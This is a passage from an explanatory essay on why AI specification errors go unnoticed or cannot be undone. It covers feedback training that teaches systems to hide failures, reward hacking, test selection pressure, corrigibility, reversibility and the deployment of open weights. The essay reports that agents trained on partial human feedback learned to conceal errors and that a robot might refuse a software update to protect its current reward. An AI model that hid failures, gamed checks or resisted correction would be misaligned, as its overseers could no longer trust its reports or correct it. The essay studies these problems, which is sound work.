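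These results come from a simplified model in which people calculate averages over every possible course of events, which real people do not do. The results also depend heavily on the user not knowing which policy she is judging, because an ideal reasoner who knew the policy and the environment exactly would give correct feedback without looking at the log. But in two experimental papers from 2024, Wen and colleagues and Denison and colleagues report that deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had limited time or saw only part of the work. The same analysis covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward.

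Lang and colleagues suggest mixing partial observations that are easy to collect with complete ones that take more work. For the installation agent, an engineer could inspect the machine itself after a sample of runs.

### Questions that nobody asks

More data does not help an evaluator who is unaware of what could go wrong. Alignment researcher John Wentworth gives an example in his essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Someone asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator to power a house, builds it and finds that it works as promised. The model could have warned that the design is easy to turn into a bomb, but nobody thought to ask. Testing how well the generator produces power would not reveal this danger either.

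A less speculative case comes from American health care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used program meant to identify patients who needed extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much help Black patients needed. For example, if hospitals spend $10,000 a year on one patient and $7,000 on another with the same illnesses, an accurate forecast of costs ranks the first patient higher. Anyone checking the forecasts against the bills would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in using cost to represent need. Someone had to compare the scores with measures of illness to find the error, and the developers have to make the program predict illness, either instead of cost or alongside it, to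 fix it.

Sometimes the evaluator knows bad behaviour when she sees it but has not thought of the situation that would produce it. A program can then search for that situation. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, supplied the underlying idea, which is to treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. The evidence is strong for the situations she had in mind and weak for others. He and Dragan turned this into a method called Assisted Reward Design. They model the designer like this:

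$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\big[\beta\, R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde{w},M})\big]$$

Here $M$ is a situation, such as a stretch of road with other cars on it. The weights $\tilde{w}$ define the reward the designer wrote, and $w^*$ define the reward that would express what she wants. The trajectory $\xi_{\tilde{w},M}$ is how the car drives in $M$ if it follows the written reward, and $R_{w^*}$ measures how well that driving matches what she wants. The better the driving a reward produces in the situations she is looking at, the more likely she is to write it. A larger $\beta$ means a more careful designer.

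From this the program works out which values of $w^*$ are still plausible. It then proposes a new situation in which her answer would reduce the uncertainty most. For example, a designer who tested her car only on an empty road might care a lot or very little about distance from other cars, and her reward would be consistent with either. Her reaction to the car driving through a narrow gap in traffic would help show which is true, so the program shows her how the car would do this, and she revises the reward if she dislikes what she sees.

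He and Dragan tested this method on a simplified task in which a car merges into the left lane. With simulated designers, it led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or choosing the most crowded ones. The car crashed in one situation where the road was nearly empty, with only two other vehicles, which a measure of difficulty based on crowding would rank as easy. In a study with 14 robotics experts, the method also produced rewards that led to the fewest violations of seven fixed criteria, such as collisions and leaving the road. Some of the situations it proposed led to near misses that broke none of the seven criteria, so a search for violations alone would not have found them.

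The method needs a simulator and a set of situations that resemble those the car will encounter in use. It must also represent what the designer cares about. In the merging task, the reward has six features, including speed, lane position and distance from obstacles. Designers can add more, but until someone does, the program has no basis for proposing situations that test anything else. It would miss the isolation unit for much the same reason that a program comparing candidate formulas misses it when none of the formulas mention the unit.

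### Harm that arrives late

Wentworth gives leaded petrol as an example of an error whose harm appears only after a long delay. The petrol made engines run more smoothly, as its makers wanted, but it also damaged people's health. He argues that only a test lasting decades and covering a large population would have revealed this damage. No one ran such a test before the petrol was sold, so the damage emerged through public use.

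Small effects also take a long time to distinguish from ordinary variation. Suppose the hospital normally has 20 infections a month and the robot's route through the isolation unit adds one more. The monthly count varies by about 4 or 5 by chance, so a single month with 21 infections would not reveal the robot's effect. After $n$ months the robot has added $n$ infections, while the chance variation in the total is about $\sqrt{20n}$. The excess reaches twice the chance variation when $n = 2\sqrt{20n}$, which gives $n = 80$. Even if the hospital knows its normal rate exactly, it needs almost seven years of data to see a reasonably clear effect.

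This delay can make the repair cycle useless even if every other part works. If engineers revise the robot's software each month and judge each version by the infection count, they will mostly be reacting to noise. They can shorten the delay by measuring an earlier step in the chain of harm. For example, staff could swab the robot's wheels in an afternoon and look for the same bacteria on the ward. But someone has to suspect that the wheels carry bacteria before thinking to swab them, so a quick test often depends on already having a theory of how the harm happens.

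### Repairs that remove only the signs

Wentworth's main example is a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on his dashboard. The easiest way to earn the reward is to stop the software from reporting errors. The dashboard improves, but the customers' experience stays the same at first and later gets worse because nobody is fixing the problems that the dashboard no longer shows. This can happen without any developer intending to deceive anyone. If managers promote the teams that report the fewest errors, those teams' practices will spread, whatever the reasons behind them.

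The same thing happens when engineers repeatedly repair a specification against one test. Suppose the specification contains ten errors that the test can detect. Each round of repair removes one error from the results, but in two of the ten rounds the engineers only stop the system from misbehaving in the situations the test covers, without fixing the cause. After ten rounds, two errors remain that the test can no longer detect, and its clean result gives people a reason to stop looking.

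Selection can also occur when each attempt starts afresh. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes training a model, auditing it in several ways, looking for the cause of any warning sign, then going back to an earlier stage of training and trying again. It warns that using the same tests many times creates "selection pressure that undermines those tests".

Some arithmetic shows when to worry. Let $g$ be the probability that a training attempt produces a sound model, and $h$ the probability that it produces a faulty one that the tests miss. In all other cases the tests catch a fault and the developers try again. The probability that a model which finally passes is faulty is then

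$$\frac{h}{g+h}$$

If 60% of attempts are sound and 2% have a fault that the tests miss, about 3% of the models that pass are faulty. If only 5% of attempts are sound and the tests still miss a fault in 2%, about 29% of the models that pass are faulty. The share rises, even with the same tests, because fewer sound models are among those that pass.

In this simple case the number of attempts does not appear in the formula, but it is evidence about $g$. Ten failures in a row would happen about 48% of the time if only 5% of attempts were sound, and about 6 times in 100,000 if 60% were. So a team should trust a pass on the eleventh attempt less than a pass on the first. Adjusting the training in response to each test result may also make undetected faults more common, as in the example with ten errors.

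Anthropic estimates that with excellent versions of all the tests it lists, developers might repeat this loop thousands of times without much harm, but with two or three tests and bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. The difference comes from independence between the tests. If each of six independent tests misses a given fault 20% of the time, all six miss it about once in 15,600 cases. But if 1% of faults are undetectable by any of the tests, adding more tests of the same kind never brings the miss rate below 1%.

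The essay recommends looking for a failure's cause before retraining, so that retraining does more than mask the first symptoms. It also proposes that a team with full knowledge of the tests try to build a bad model that passes them. If the team succeeds, the tests need work. Failure is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be faulty in many more ways than the team could try.

Anthropic is nevertheless fairly optimistic about detection. It reported in 2025 that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough pre-release testing clearly could not have caught. This is some evidence for optimism, but weaker than it might seem, because developers are least likely to know about the cases that all their tests missed.

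Human designers can select for hidden errors in the same way when they revise rewards by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that disclosed how they designed their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. This tests the reward only with one learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats an alternative in the setup where the designer tested it but does worse than the alternative across a wider range of setups.

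They studied this in a version of Singh and colleagues' simulated world, in which a thirsty agent cannot eat. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how much time the agents spent not hungry. Changing the algorithm or its settings produced largely unrelated rankings. Of the 30 practitioners who wrote rewards for this world, 68% overfit them.

Many of their rewards also encoded the wrong task, and a designer can easily mistake such a reward for a successful repair. For example, if the reward is at least as high for being hungry but not thirsty as for being well fed, the best policy is to go to the water and keep drinking. An agent that has not trained long enough to discover this may still eat, so its designer sees the behaviour she wanted and keeps the reward. If she later switches to a better algorithm, the agent may learn to keep drinking instead. She could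 guard against this by training with several algorithms before accepting a reward, or by computing the best policy directly if the world is small enough.

### Whether human feedback is uniquely bad

Wentworth uses the example of the software executive to argue against reinforcement learning from human feedback. He accepts that it will fix some problems but says it hides the rest, because training favours whatever evaluators systematically overlook. He calls it uniquely terrible among proposals for aligning AI because it is the only one he knows of that makes problems less visible.

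In the installation example, the agent could have logged its failures, but training on feedback taught it to hide them. So feedback training can create silent failures as well as fail to remove existing ones.

"Uniquely" is harder to defend. The executive's scheme is a written reward for a measured quantity, with no human judging individual pieces of work. A robot penalised for each complaint would learn to avoid the people who complain, even if no one had compared its behaviours in pairs. The equation behind Lang and colleagues' theorem holds for any judge, human or not, whose view is incomplete and whose judgement the policy is trained to satisfy. Anthropic's warning likewise applies to any test that developers use repeatedly to decide which models to keep. Tools that check a reward against human opinion have a related limit. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure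 of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's preferences, and cautions that it can mislead if her stated preferences don't reflect what she believes.

A narrower version of Wentworth's claim is correct. With a written reward, a person who watches the result is a separate check on the reward. The raters of the humanoid robots could see at once that flailing was not walking, even though it earned a high reward. If engineers had trained the robots on those raters' judgements, the flailing would probably have stopped, but the raters would no longer have been an independent check, because the robots would have been optimised to satisfy them. Contact force and anything else the video doesn't show would still have gone unchecked.

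Whether this is a bad trade depends on what the evaluators can see. Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which people can see 90. Training on their feedback might remove all 90. The system would then be much better, although the remaining 10 faults would all be hidden. If training instead removes 60 and teaches the system to hide the other 30, 40 hidden faults remain. That is still fewer than 100, but nobody is working on them, and people may give the system more to do because its record looks clean. Wentworth argues from analogies and does not measure how often either outcome occurs.

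Developers can keep some evaluators and measurements out of training. A force sensor whose readings never enter the reward can still show that the robot is hurting the patient. The sensor stops being an independent check once engineers use its readings to choose between policies.

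## Failures that can and cannot be undone

Suppose the hospital swabs the delivery robot's wheels and finds that the robot has been carrying bacteria out of the isolation unit. The hospital can now see the failure and trace it to the missing clause. But it may not be able to put everything right, because a repair has to undo several different things, and some of them may be irreversible.

### Four things that may be reversible

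- *The state of the world.* Staff can disinfect the wheels and the ward within a day.
- *The harm to the people affected.* A patient who caught an infection may recover fully, recover with damaged lungs, or die. Money can compensate a family without restoring what they lost.
- *The release of the system.* The hospital can park its robot at once. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back, because other people have copies.
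- *The ability to change the objective.* Engineers need a working way to load the corrected formula into the robot.

Any of these can be possible when another is not. If a hospital's software sends a patient's records to the wrong people, technicians can restore every computer to its earlier state, but the recipients will still know what they read. Switching a system off can prevent further harm, but it doesn't undo anything the system has already done.

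### Reversibility as a way back

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, allows an exact definition of reversibility. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

One state is reachable from another if some policy has a chance of getting there. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) uses reachability to model actions that an agent cannot undo, such as dropping a glass when it has only glue to mend it. A process is communicating if every state is reachable from every other. In a multichain process, the agent can enter a group of states from which it cannot return to where it was.

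Whether a failure can be undone depends on who can act. A cleaning robot wedged under a sofa may have no action that frees it, but its owner can lift it out. Dai represents this help by adding a reset, an action that always returns the process to a fixed starting state and earns no reward. Under mild conditions, adding a reset makes the process communicating. Robot developers provide a similar reset when they replace worn parts or clear a workspace between attempts.

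Resets take time and money, and they may not be available to a robot in service. Dai therefore judges a learning algorithm by how many resets it uses as well as by the reward it earns. In a small simulation, an algorithm that was given the effect of a reset in advance earned more reward with fewer resets than two algorithms that had to learn it. Dai calls these results preliminary.

Returning to exactly the same state is often more than anyone needs. Nobody wants the cream back out of their coffee, for example. Dai therefore defines a process as recoverable if

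$$\max_s g^*(s) - \min_{s'} g^*(s') = 0$$

where $g^*(s)$ is the highest average reward per step that any policy can earn in the long run after starting in state $s$. In a recoverable process, no starting state leaves the agent with worse long-run prospects than any other.

This definition is too loose for judging repairs, because a single loss has no effect on an average over an unlimited future. Suppose a clean floor is worth 10 a day and the handwoven rug is worth 2,000. If the robot ruins the rug in its first week and then cleans perfectly, the loss averages 0.20 a day over 10,000 days and keeps shrinking towards zero. The definition also carries over any error in the reward. If the robot is rewarded for dirt in the bin, wool from the ruined rug adds to its reward.

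A definition suited to repair has to use the intended behaviour and count one-off losses. Let a failure move the world from state $s_0$ to state $s_1$, and let $G$ be the set of states that the people affected would accept as at least as good as $s_0$. The failure is reversible at cost $c$ if the people and machines available have some policy $\pi$ for which

$$\Pr_\pi(\text{reach } G \text{ from } s_1) \geq 1 - \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}] \leq c$$

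Here $\delta$ is the small chance that restoration will fail that they are willing to accept. Better tools make more policies available. If the rug came from a shop, $G$ includes every state in which the house has an identical rug, so the policy is to buy one. For the grandmother's rug, $G$ may contain no state that anyone can still reach.

Dai's learning algorithms observe their reward at every step, so they can detect a bad situation when the reward is low. This works only if the reward is specified correctly. An algorithm rewarded for the contents of the bin would never call for a reset while it was pulling up the rug, because its reward would stay high.

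### Accepting correction

A corrigible system lets people stop it or change its objective, and does not act to prevent the change or reverse it afterwards. Corrigibility describes how the system behaves, whereas reversibility depends on the world and on the tools people have.

A system can be corrigible without its failures being reversible, and vice versa. The vacuum cleaner that ruined the rug was corrigible, since it accepted its new reward without trouble, but the harm was permanent. A program that learned to disable the pause button inside a simulated game would not be corrigible, but its engineers could end the simulation from outside and start again with nothing lost.

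One reason to expect trouble with corrigibility is that a system may compare its options using the objective it already has. The robot that tipped out its bin collected 1,040 grams a day under its faulty reward, while normal cleaning collected 40. A more sophisticated robot might predict that a software update would make it clean normally. Under its current reward, accepting the update would then score 1,000 grams a day less than staying offline. The robot doesn't need to dislike correction to stay offline, because it ranks plans only by the total it was built to increase. An ordinary vacuum cleaner doesn't have this problem because it can't predict the effects of updates.

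The state of the Markov decision process can include the system's current objective. Correcting the system then means moving it from a state with the old objective to a state with the new one. The system is corrigible if nothing in its policy makes this move less likely once people have asked for it.

### Viking 1 and the loss of the update channel

People can also lose the ability to correct a machine that does nothing to resist them. The American lander Viking 1 touched down on Mars in July 1976. No technician could reach it, but engineers could send it new software by radio. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which draws a wider argument about AI from space probes, describes how they lost that ability. On 11 November 1982, the engineers sent an update meant to protect the ageing battery from discharging below a minimum voltage. The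 update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates.

NASA also dates the loss to that day and attributes it to a faulty command from Earth. According to NASA JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*, engineers spent months sending further commands before they gave up. They had expected the lander to keep sending data until 1994.

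The engineers noticed that something was wrong, and the lander was not resisting correction. They could have reloaded the old software if the lander had been on a workbench, but on Mars they could reload it only through the antenna that the update had just disabled. The mistake was irreversible because it affected communication. If the same mistake had been in the software for the weather instruments, the engineers could still have sent a correction.

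Designers can guard against losing the channel by keeping the code that receives updates separate from the code that updates can alter. They can also have the machine restore its previous software if it receives no messages for a set number of days. Both safeguards depend on parts that can fail, so they make the loss less likely but do not rule it out.

### What a trial is worth

Some arithmetic shows why a developer needs failures to be both visible and reversible. Suppose her specification is right with probability 0.8. Deploying the system then gains 10, but if the specification is wrong, deployment loses 50. The expected value is

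$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 50 = -2$$

so she should not deploy. Now suppose she can first run a reversible trial that costs 1. If it always reveals an error, she deploys only when the specification is right, and the expected value rises to $0.8 \times 10 - 1 = 7$. If it reveals an error only half the time, she still deploys a faulty system with probability 0.1, and the value is $8 - 0.1 \times 50 - 1 = 2$. If it reveals nothing and she deploys anyway, she has paid for the trial without reducing the risk, and the value is −3.

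Most of that last loss comes from misplaced confidence. A developer who knew the trial was blind would not deploy afterwards, so she would lose only 1, from running the trial. She loses more if she takes a clean result as evidence that the specification is right.

A trial can be just as useless when everyone sees the failure. Suppose the trial exposes every error, but a faulty system does its full damage of 50 during the trial and nobody can undo it. The value is again $8 - 10 - 1 = -3$. More generally, let $q$ be the probability that the trial reveals an error if there is one, and let $r$ be the share of the loss that she then avoids or recovers. If she deploys whenever she sees no error, the expected value is

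$$V = -3 + 10\,qr$$

The two quantities multiply, so if either is zero, raising the other does not help. The trial and deployment together are worthwhile only if $qr$ is above 0.3. When both quantities are one half, $qr$ is 0.25 and $V$ is −0.5, so she would do better to abandon the project.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of land development to argue that choices which are hard to undo call for extra caution. A developer who leaves a wild valley alone can still build there later, but one who builds now cannot easily restore it. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, they should be more reluctant to build now than a comparison of average benefits would suggest. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

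Without a trial, the AI developer's best decision is not to deploy, which is worth 0. The option to run a perfect trial first raises her expected value to 8, before subtracting the cost of the trial. If the trial catches only half of the errors, the option is worth 3. If it catches a fifth of them or fewer, the option is worth nothing, because even a clean result would not justify deployment. Delay is therefore valuable only if she could learn something during it that would change her decision.

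### When risks multiply over many rounds

A deployed system makes decisions continually, and a small risk in each can add up to near certainty. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They use "catastrophe" to mean any harm that nobody can repair, including a serious medical error or a car crash.

In each round $t$, an agent meets a situation $x_t$ and takes an action $y_t$. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the probability that this round causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all $T$ rounds is then

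$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

If each round is safe with probability 0.999, the agent gets through 1,000 rounds with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. To raise that to 99%, the risk per round would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Most learning theory instead adds up the payoffs and aims for a good average, but here an average of 0.999 over 1,000 rounds makes catastrophe more likely than not.

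The agent can't learn safety by trying actions and seeing which ones end badly, because even one catastrophe is too many. So Plaut and colleagues give it a mentor, whom it can ask in any round to show it what to do. The agent should end up nearly as safe as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

They also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for any other situation $x'$

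$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \leq L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The left side is the change in safety when the agent uses advice from $x'$ in situation $x$. The right side is a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1-millimetre spot.

Plaut and colleagues prove that safety is impossible in general, even with this assumption. If the share of rounds in which an algorithm asks its mentor questions shrinks towards zero, then in the worst case the algorithm becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

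The proof constructs a world that is hard to learn. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into many short sections. In each section, one action has no risk and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in another. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, an agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections, so at least 90% of the rounds fall in sections where it has to guess. About half of those guesses are wrong, which makes 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and the average is 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of getting through all of them is about $e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}$, or 1 in 77,000.

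Learning becomes possible again if the mentor's policy is simple enough. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that class must be learnable in the ordinary setting where mistakes are not catastrophic. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension. With two actions, it is the largest number of situations in which policies from the class can produce every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "stop if the obstacle is closer than $d$ metres" have a VC dimension of 1. The robot can either stop or drive on when it meets a single obstacle, depending on $d$, but no value of $d$ makes it stop for the farther of two obstacles and drive on towards the nearer.

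Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that works if this dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated on a few special cases. If a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite, the algorithm works even when an adversary chooses the situations. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor. Before taking an action, it asks for help if the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. The weighting limits how many mistakes the algorithm makes, and asking for help limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number of rounds grows, the gap between the algorithm's overall safety and the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks for help.

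In this model, the agent has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and the mentor has to know what to do in it. Nobody has to recognise a failure after it happens. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. The guarantee depends on whether the mentor knows what to do. If a nurse who doesn't know the isolation rule guides the hospital robot, the robot will learn to drive confidently through the unit.

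### Earning reward without a second chance

An agent can often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in a Markov decision process where some moves are irreversible and there are no resets.

A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. An agent chooses once between two actions, one of which brings high reward forever and the other low reward forever. Without outside information, it cannot tell them apart, and trying either one commits it to that outcome permanently. A better algorithm would not help. Earlier work avoided the problem by assuming resets, recoverable errors or prior knowledge of what is safe.

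Other work judged the agent only by how well it acted from the state it had reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows her own path. If she reaches Heaven and the agent does not, the agent falls further behind at every step.

Their main theorem is that, under assumptions like those of the earlier paper, an agent can come arbitrarily close to the mentor's average reward per step while asking for help in a share of steps that approaches zero. This holds even with infinitely many states, so the agent doesn't have to see any state twice. The agent may still fall behind the mentor in total reward, because the result only covers the average.

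The agent can need to ask a very large number of questions. If $n$ numbers describe a state, the bound on the number of questions in $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when $n = 1$ and about 534,000 when $n = 10$, which is more than one question every two steps. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that collecting examples beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

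They say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a perfect measure of how far each state is from earlier ones, and reliable detection of unfamiliar situations is an unsolved problem. The agent must also see the full state, so the algorithm does not cover the partial views that caused so much trouble for human evaluators. The model also leaves out near misses. People who survive food poisoning become more careful about food, and a developer can learn a great deal from a failure that was serious but not final. Repair by trial and error may therefore still work where catastrophes are possible, but the impossibility result shows that the information has to come from something other than the catastrophe itself.

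### An incomplete objective and regular updates

Damage can also build up gradually, which gives people time to intervene. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can write only $J < L$ of them into a robot's objective. She wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

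They show that the robot will drive her utility, meaning how good the outcome is for her, below any given level under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad for her. Mathematically, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be closed and bounded for every $u$. Second, some attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. The result then holds whichever attributes she included in the objective and however the robot optimises them.

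A typical cause is diminishing returns. Suppose a program divides 10 units of a website's users' attention between posts that bring in revenue ($x$ units) and posts that keep the community healthy ($y$ units). The website owner's utility is $\ln x + \ln y$, but she gives the program only $x$ as its objective.

| Revenue posts | Community posts | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
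| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 |

From the third row to the fourth, revenue posts increase by about 0.1 per cent, while utility falls by 4.61. The program continues because any gain in $x$ counts as an improvement. If a rule reserved one unit for the community, the damage would stop at the second row. The theorem therefore requires that the missing attribute can fall far enough.

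Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person step in at regular intervals. Each time, she sees everything that has happened and may keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off. This is still not enough if the robot can be wasteful. Before she can react, it might destroy a huge amount of something she forgot to mention for a tiny gain in something she did mention. The only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is then to switch the robot off immediately.

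So the paper assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only as far as it needs to in order to increase a mentioned one. The person should then mention the $J$ attributes that currently give her the most value per unit of resources. Small improvements in the objective now make her better off, so she gains in every interval between updates as long as the robot doesn't move too far in any of them. This guarantee ends when the attributes at the top of her list give her equal value per unit of resources.

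On the website, an extra unit of the scarcer type of post adds more to the owner's utility. Suppose she starts with 8 units of revenue posts and 2 of community posts, which gives her a utility of 2.77. She tells the program to increase community posts, and each day it replaces one unit of revenue posts with one of community posts. Whether this helps or harms her depends on how often she checks. If she returns after three days, the split is 5 and 5 and her utility has risen to 3.22. After six days, the split is 2 and 8 and her utility is back to 2.77. After seven days she is worse off than when she started, and her utility falls without limit as the eighth day ends.

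As another remedy, they consider having the robot leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain on the objective is a gain for her. They prove that combining this with regular updates leads to the best possible outcome. But it is hard to make a robot leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down.

These results assume that the person sees the whole state, including the attributes she left out of the objective, and knows at each moment which of them matter most to her. Her only limitation is that she can't write them all down at once. If she saw only the revenue figures, she would have no reason to change anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the robot must also leave her free to update the objective, so the results assume corrigibility too. Nothing in the model is permanently lost, so an owner who returns late can move attention back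 to community posts, whereas on a real website the people who left might not come back.

### Caution where nobody tested the specification

When people cannot watch a system closely enough or undo what happens, they may want it to hold back on its own in situations its specification was not written for. Inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, offers a way to do this.

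Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a test in a simulated landscape, where a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She checks her reward on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava, which she never thought about. Her reward is not a reliable guide to lava, because any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her map. The robot therefore treats a wide range of values as plausible.

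It then has to act on that uncertainty. Let $\phi(\xi)$ count the features of a route $\xi$, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and let $W$ be a sample of plausible weights for those features. The robot can choose the route that does best under the least favourable weights:

$$\xi^* \in \arg\max_{\xi} \; \min_{w \in W} \; w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

A robot's uncertainty about whether lava is harmful protects it only if its planning penalises uncertainty. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the robot's score. A direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour takes 10 steps and avoids it. If the lava square might change the score by −20, 0 or +20 with equal probability, the average change is 0. A robot that plans by averages therefore scores the direct route at −6 and the detour at −10, and takes the direct route. A cautious robot gives the direct route its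 worst possible score, −26, and takes the detour.

In the experiments, the cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier had first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot was fairly likely to meet a lava square that the classifier had mislabelled as target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the robot had to find a reward that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels and also work out how uncertain that reward was. In another test, two sensors had always agreed on the training map but disagreed about some squares on the new one. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

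The worst case also depends on what the robot compares each route with. The comparison that worked best in these tests was with typical behaviour on the designer's own map, and it made the robot tend to stay close to what she had already seen.

This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would have been good. It would walk around a pot of gold for the same reason that it walks around lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer. They also note that the range of rewards it considers must include something close to what she actually wants. If the robot's sensors cannot distinguish the hospital's isolation unit from any other corridor, the robot has no unfamiliar feature to be cautious about.

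The method assumes that the designer noticed any failures in the old situation, though it doesn't require anyone to notice them in the new one. It treats her reward as good evidence of what she wants wherever she tested it. If the vacuum cleaner pulled wool out of the rug during testing, and its designer saw only a clean floor and a rising total, the method would treat her approval as evidence that she didn't mind losing the wool. The more competent it assumed her to be, the more weight it would give that evidence.

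## How the scope of deployment affects detection and damage

Deployment scope is the number of copies, users and tasks a system has, together with its permissions and how long it runs. It affects how soon people see a failure and how much damage the failure has done by then. A designer who tests her vacuum cleaner in one living room sees very little of what it would do in a million homes. Selling it widely would show her more of its faults, but each fault would do more harm before she could correct it.

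### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described this conflict in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, traces his argument to two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects: people must know that it has or will have these effects, and they must be able to change the technology. These conditions tend to hold at different times. Early on, people can easily change the technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, change is slow and expensive.

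Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, manufacturers could have altered its design without much trouble, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but other technologies have grown up around the car, and changing it would mean changing many of them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also describes groups that gather around a technology, want it to continue and obstruct attempts to control it.

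*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI, points out that he did not think it was hopeless. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and correct at little expense. He called such decisions corrigible, a broader use of the word than for an AI system that accepts correction. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list other remedies he proposed, such as keeping several technical options open so that nobody depends on one.

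Croy objects that ease of correction costs money. A developer can't spend everything on finding and fixing errors, and to decide how much to spend she needs some idea of how often errors will occur and how bad they will be. Collingridge held that nobody can predict this for a new technology. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees, and that with most technologies developers are somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. Software developers are often in this position, because before releasing a system they can at least put limits on how often it will fail.

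### Remote updates and downloaded weights

Software that its maker can update remotely is much easier to correct after wide release than a physical product. In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to replace a faulty version of GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, for all users. No car maker could recall every car that fast. But remote updates don't make faults easier to find before release, and OpenAI recognised this one only afterwards. An update that is easy to send can also be hard for users to adapt to. A hospital that has trained its staff around one version of a scheduling program may not be able to cope with a sudden change in its behaviour.

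The dilemma applies fully when a developer publishes a model's weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast the GPT‑4o update, which OpenAI could withdraw, with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had released for download and could not withdraw. That model had over 3 million downloads a month from a single website.

Developers who host a model can monitor its use, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that they lose all these powers over a downloaded copy, which its new owner can modify or connect to other tools without their knowledge. They can publish a corrected version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that they cannot make anyone install it. Products that other developers have built with the model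 also inherit its flaws.

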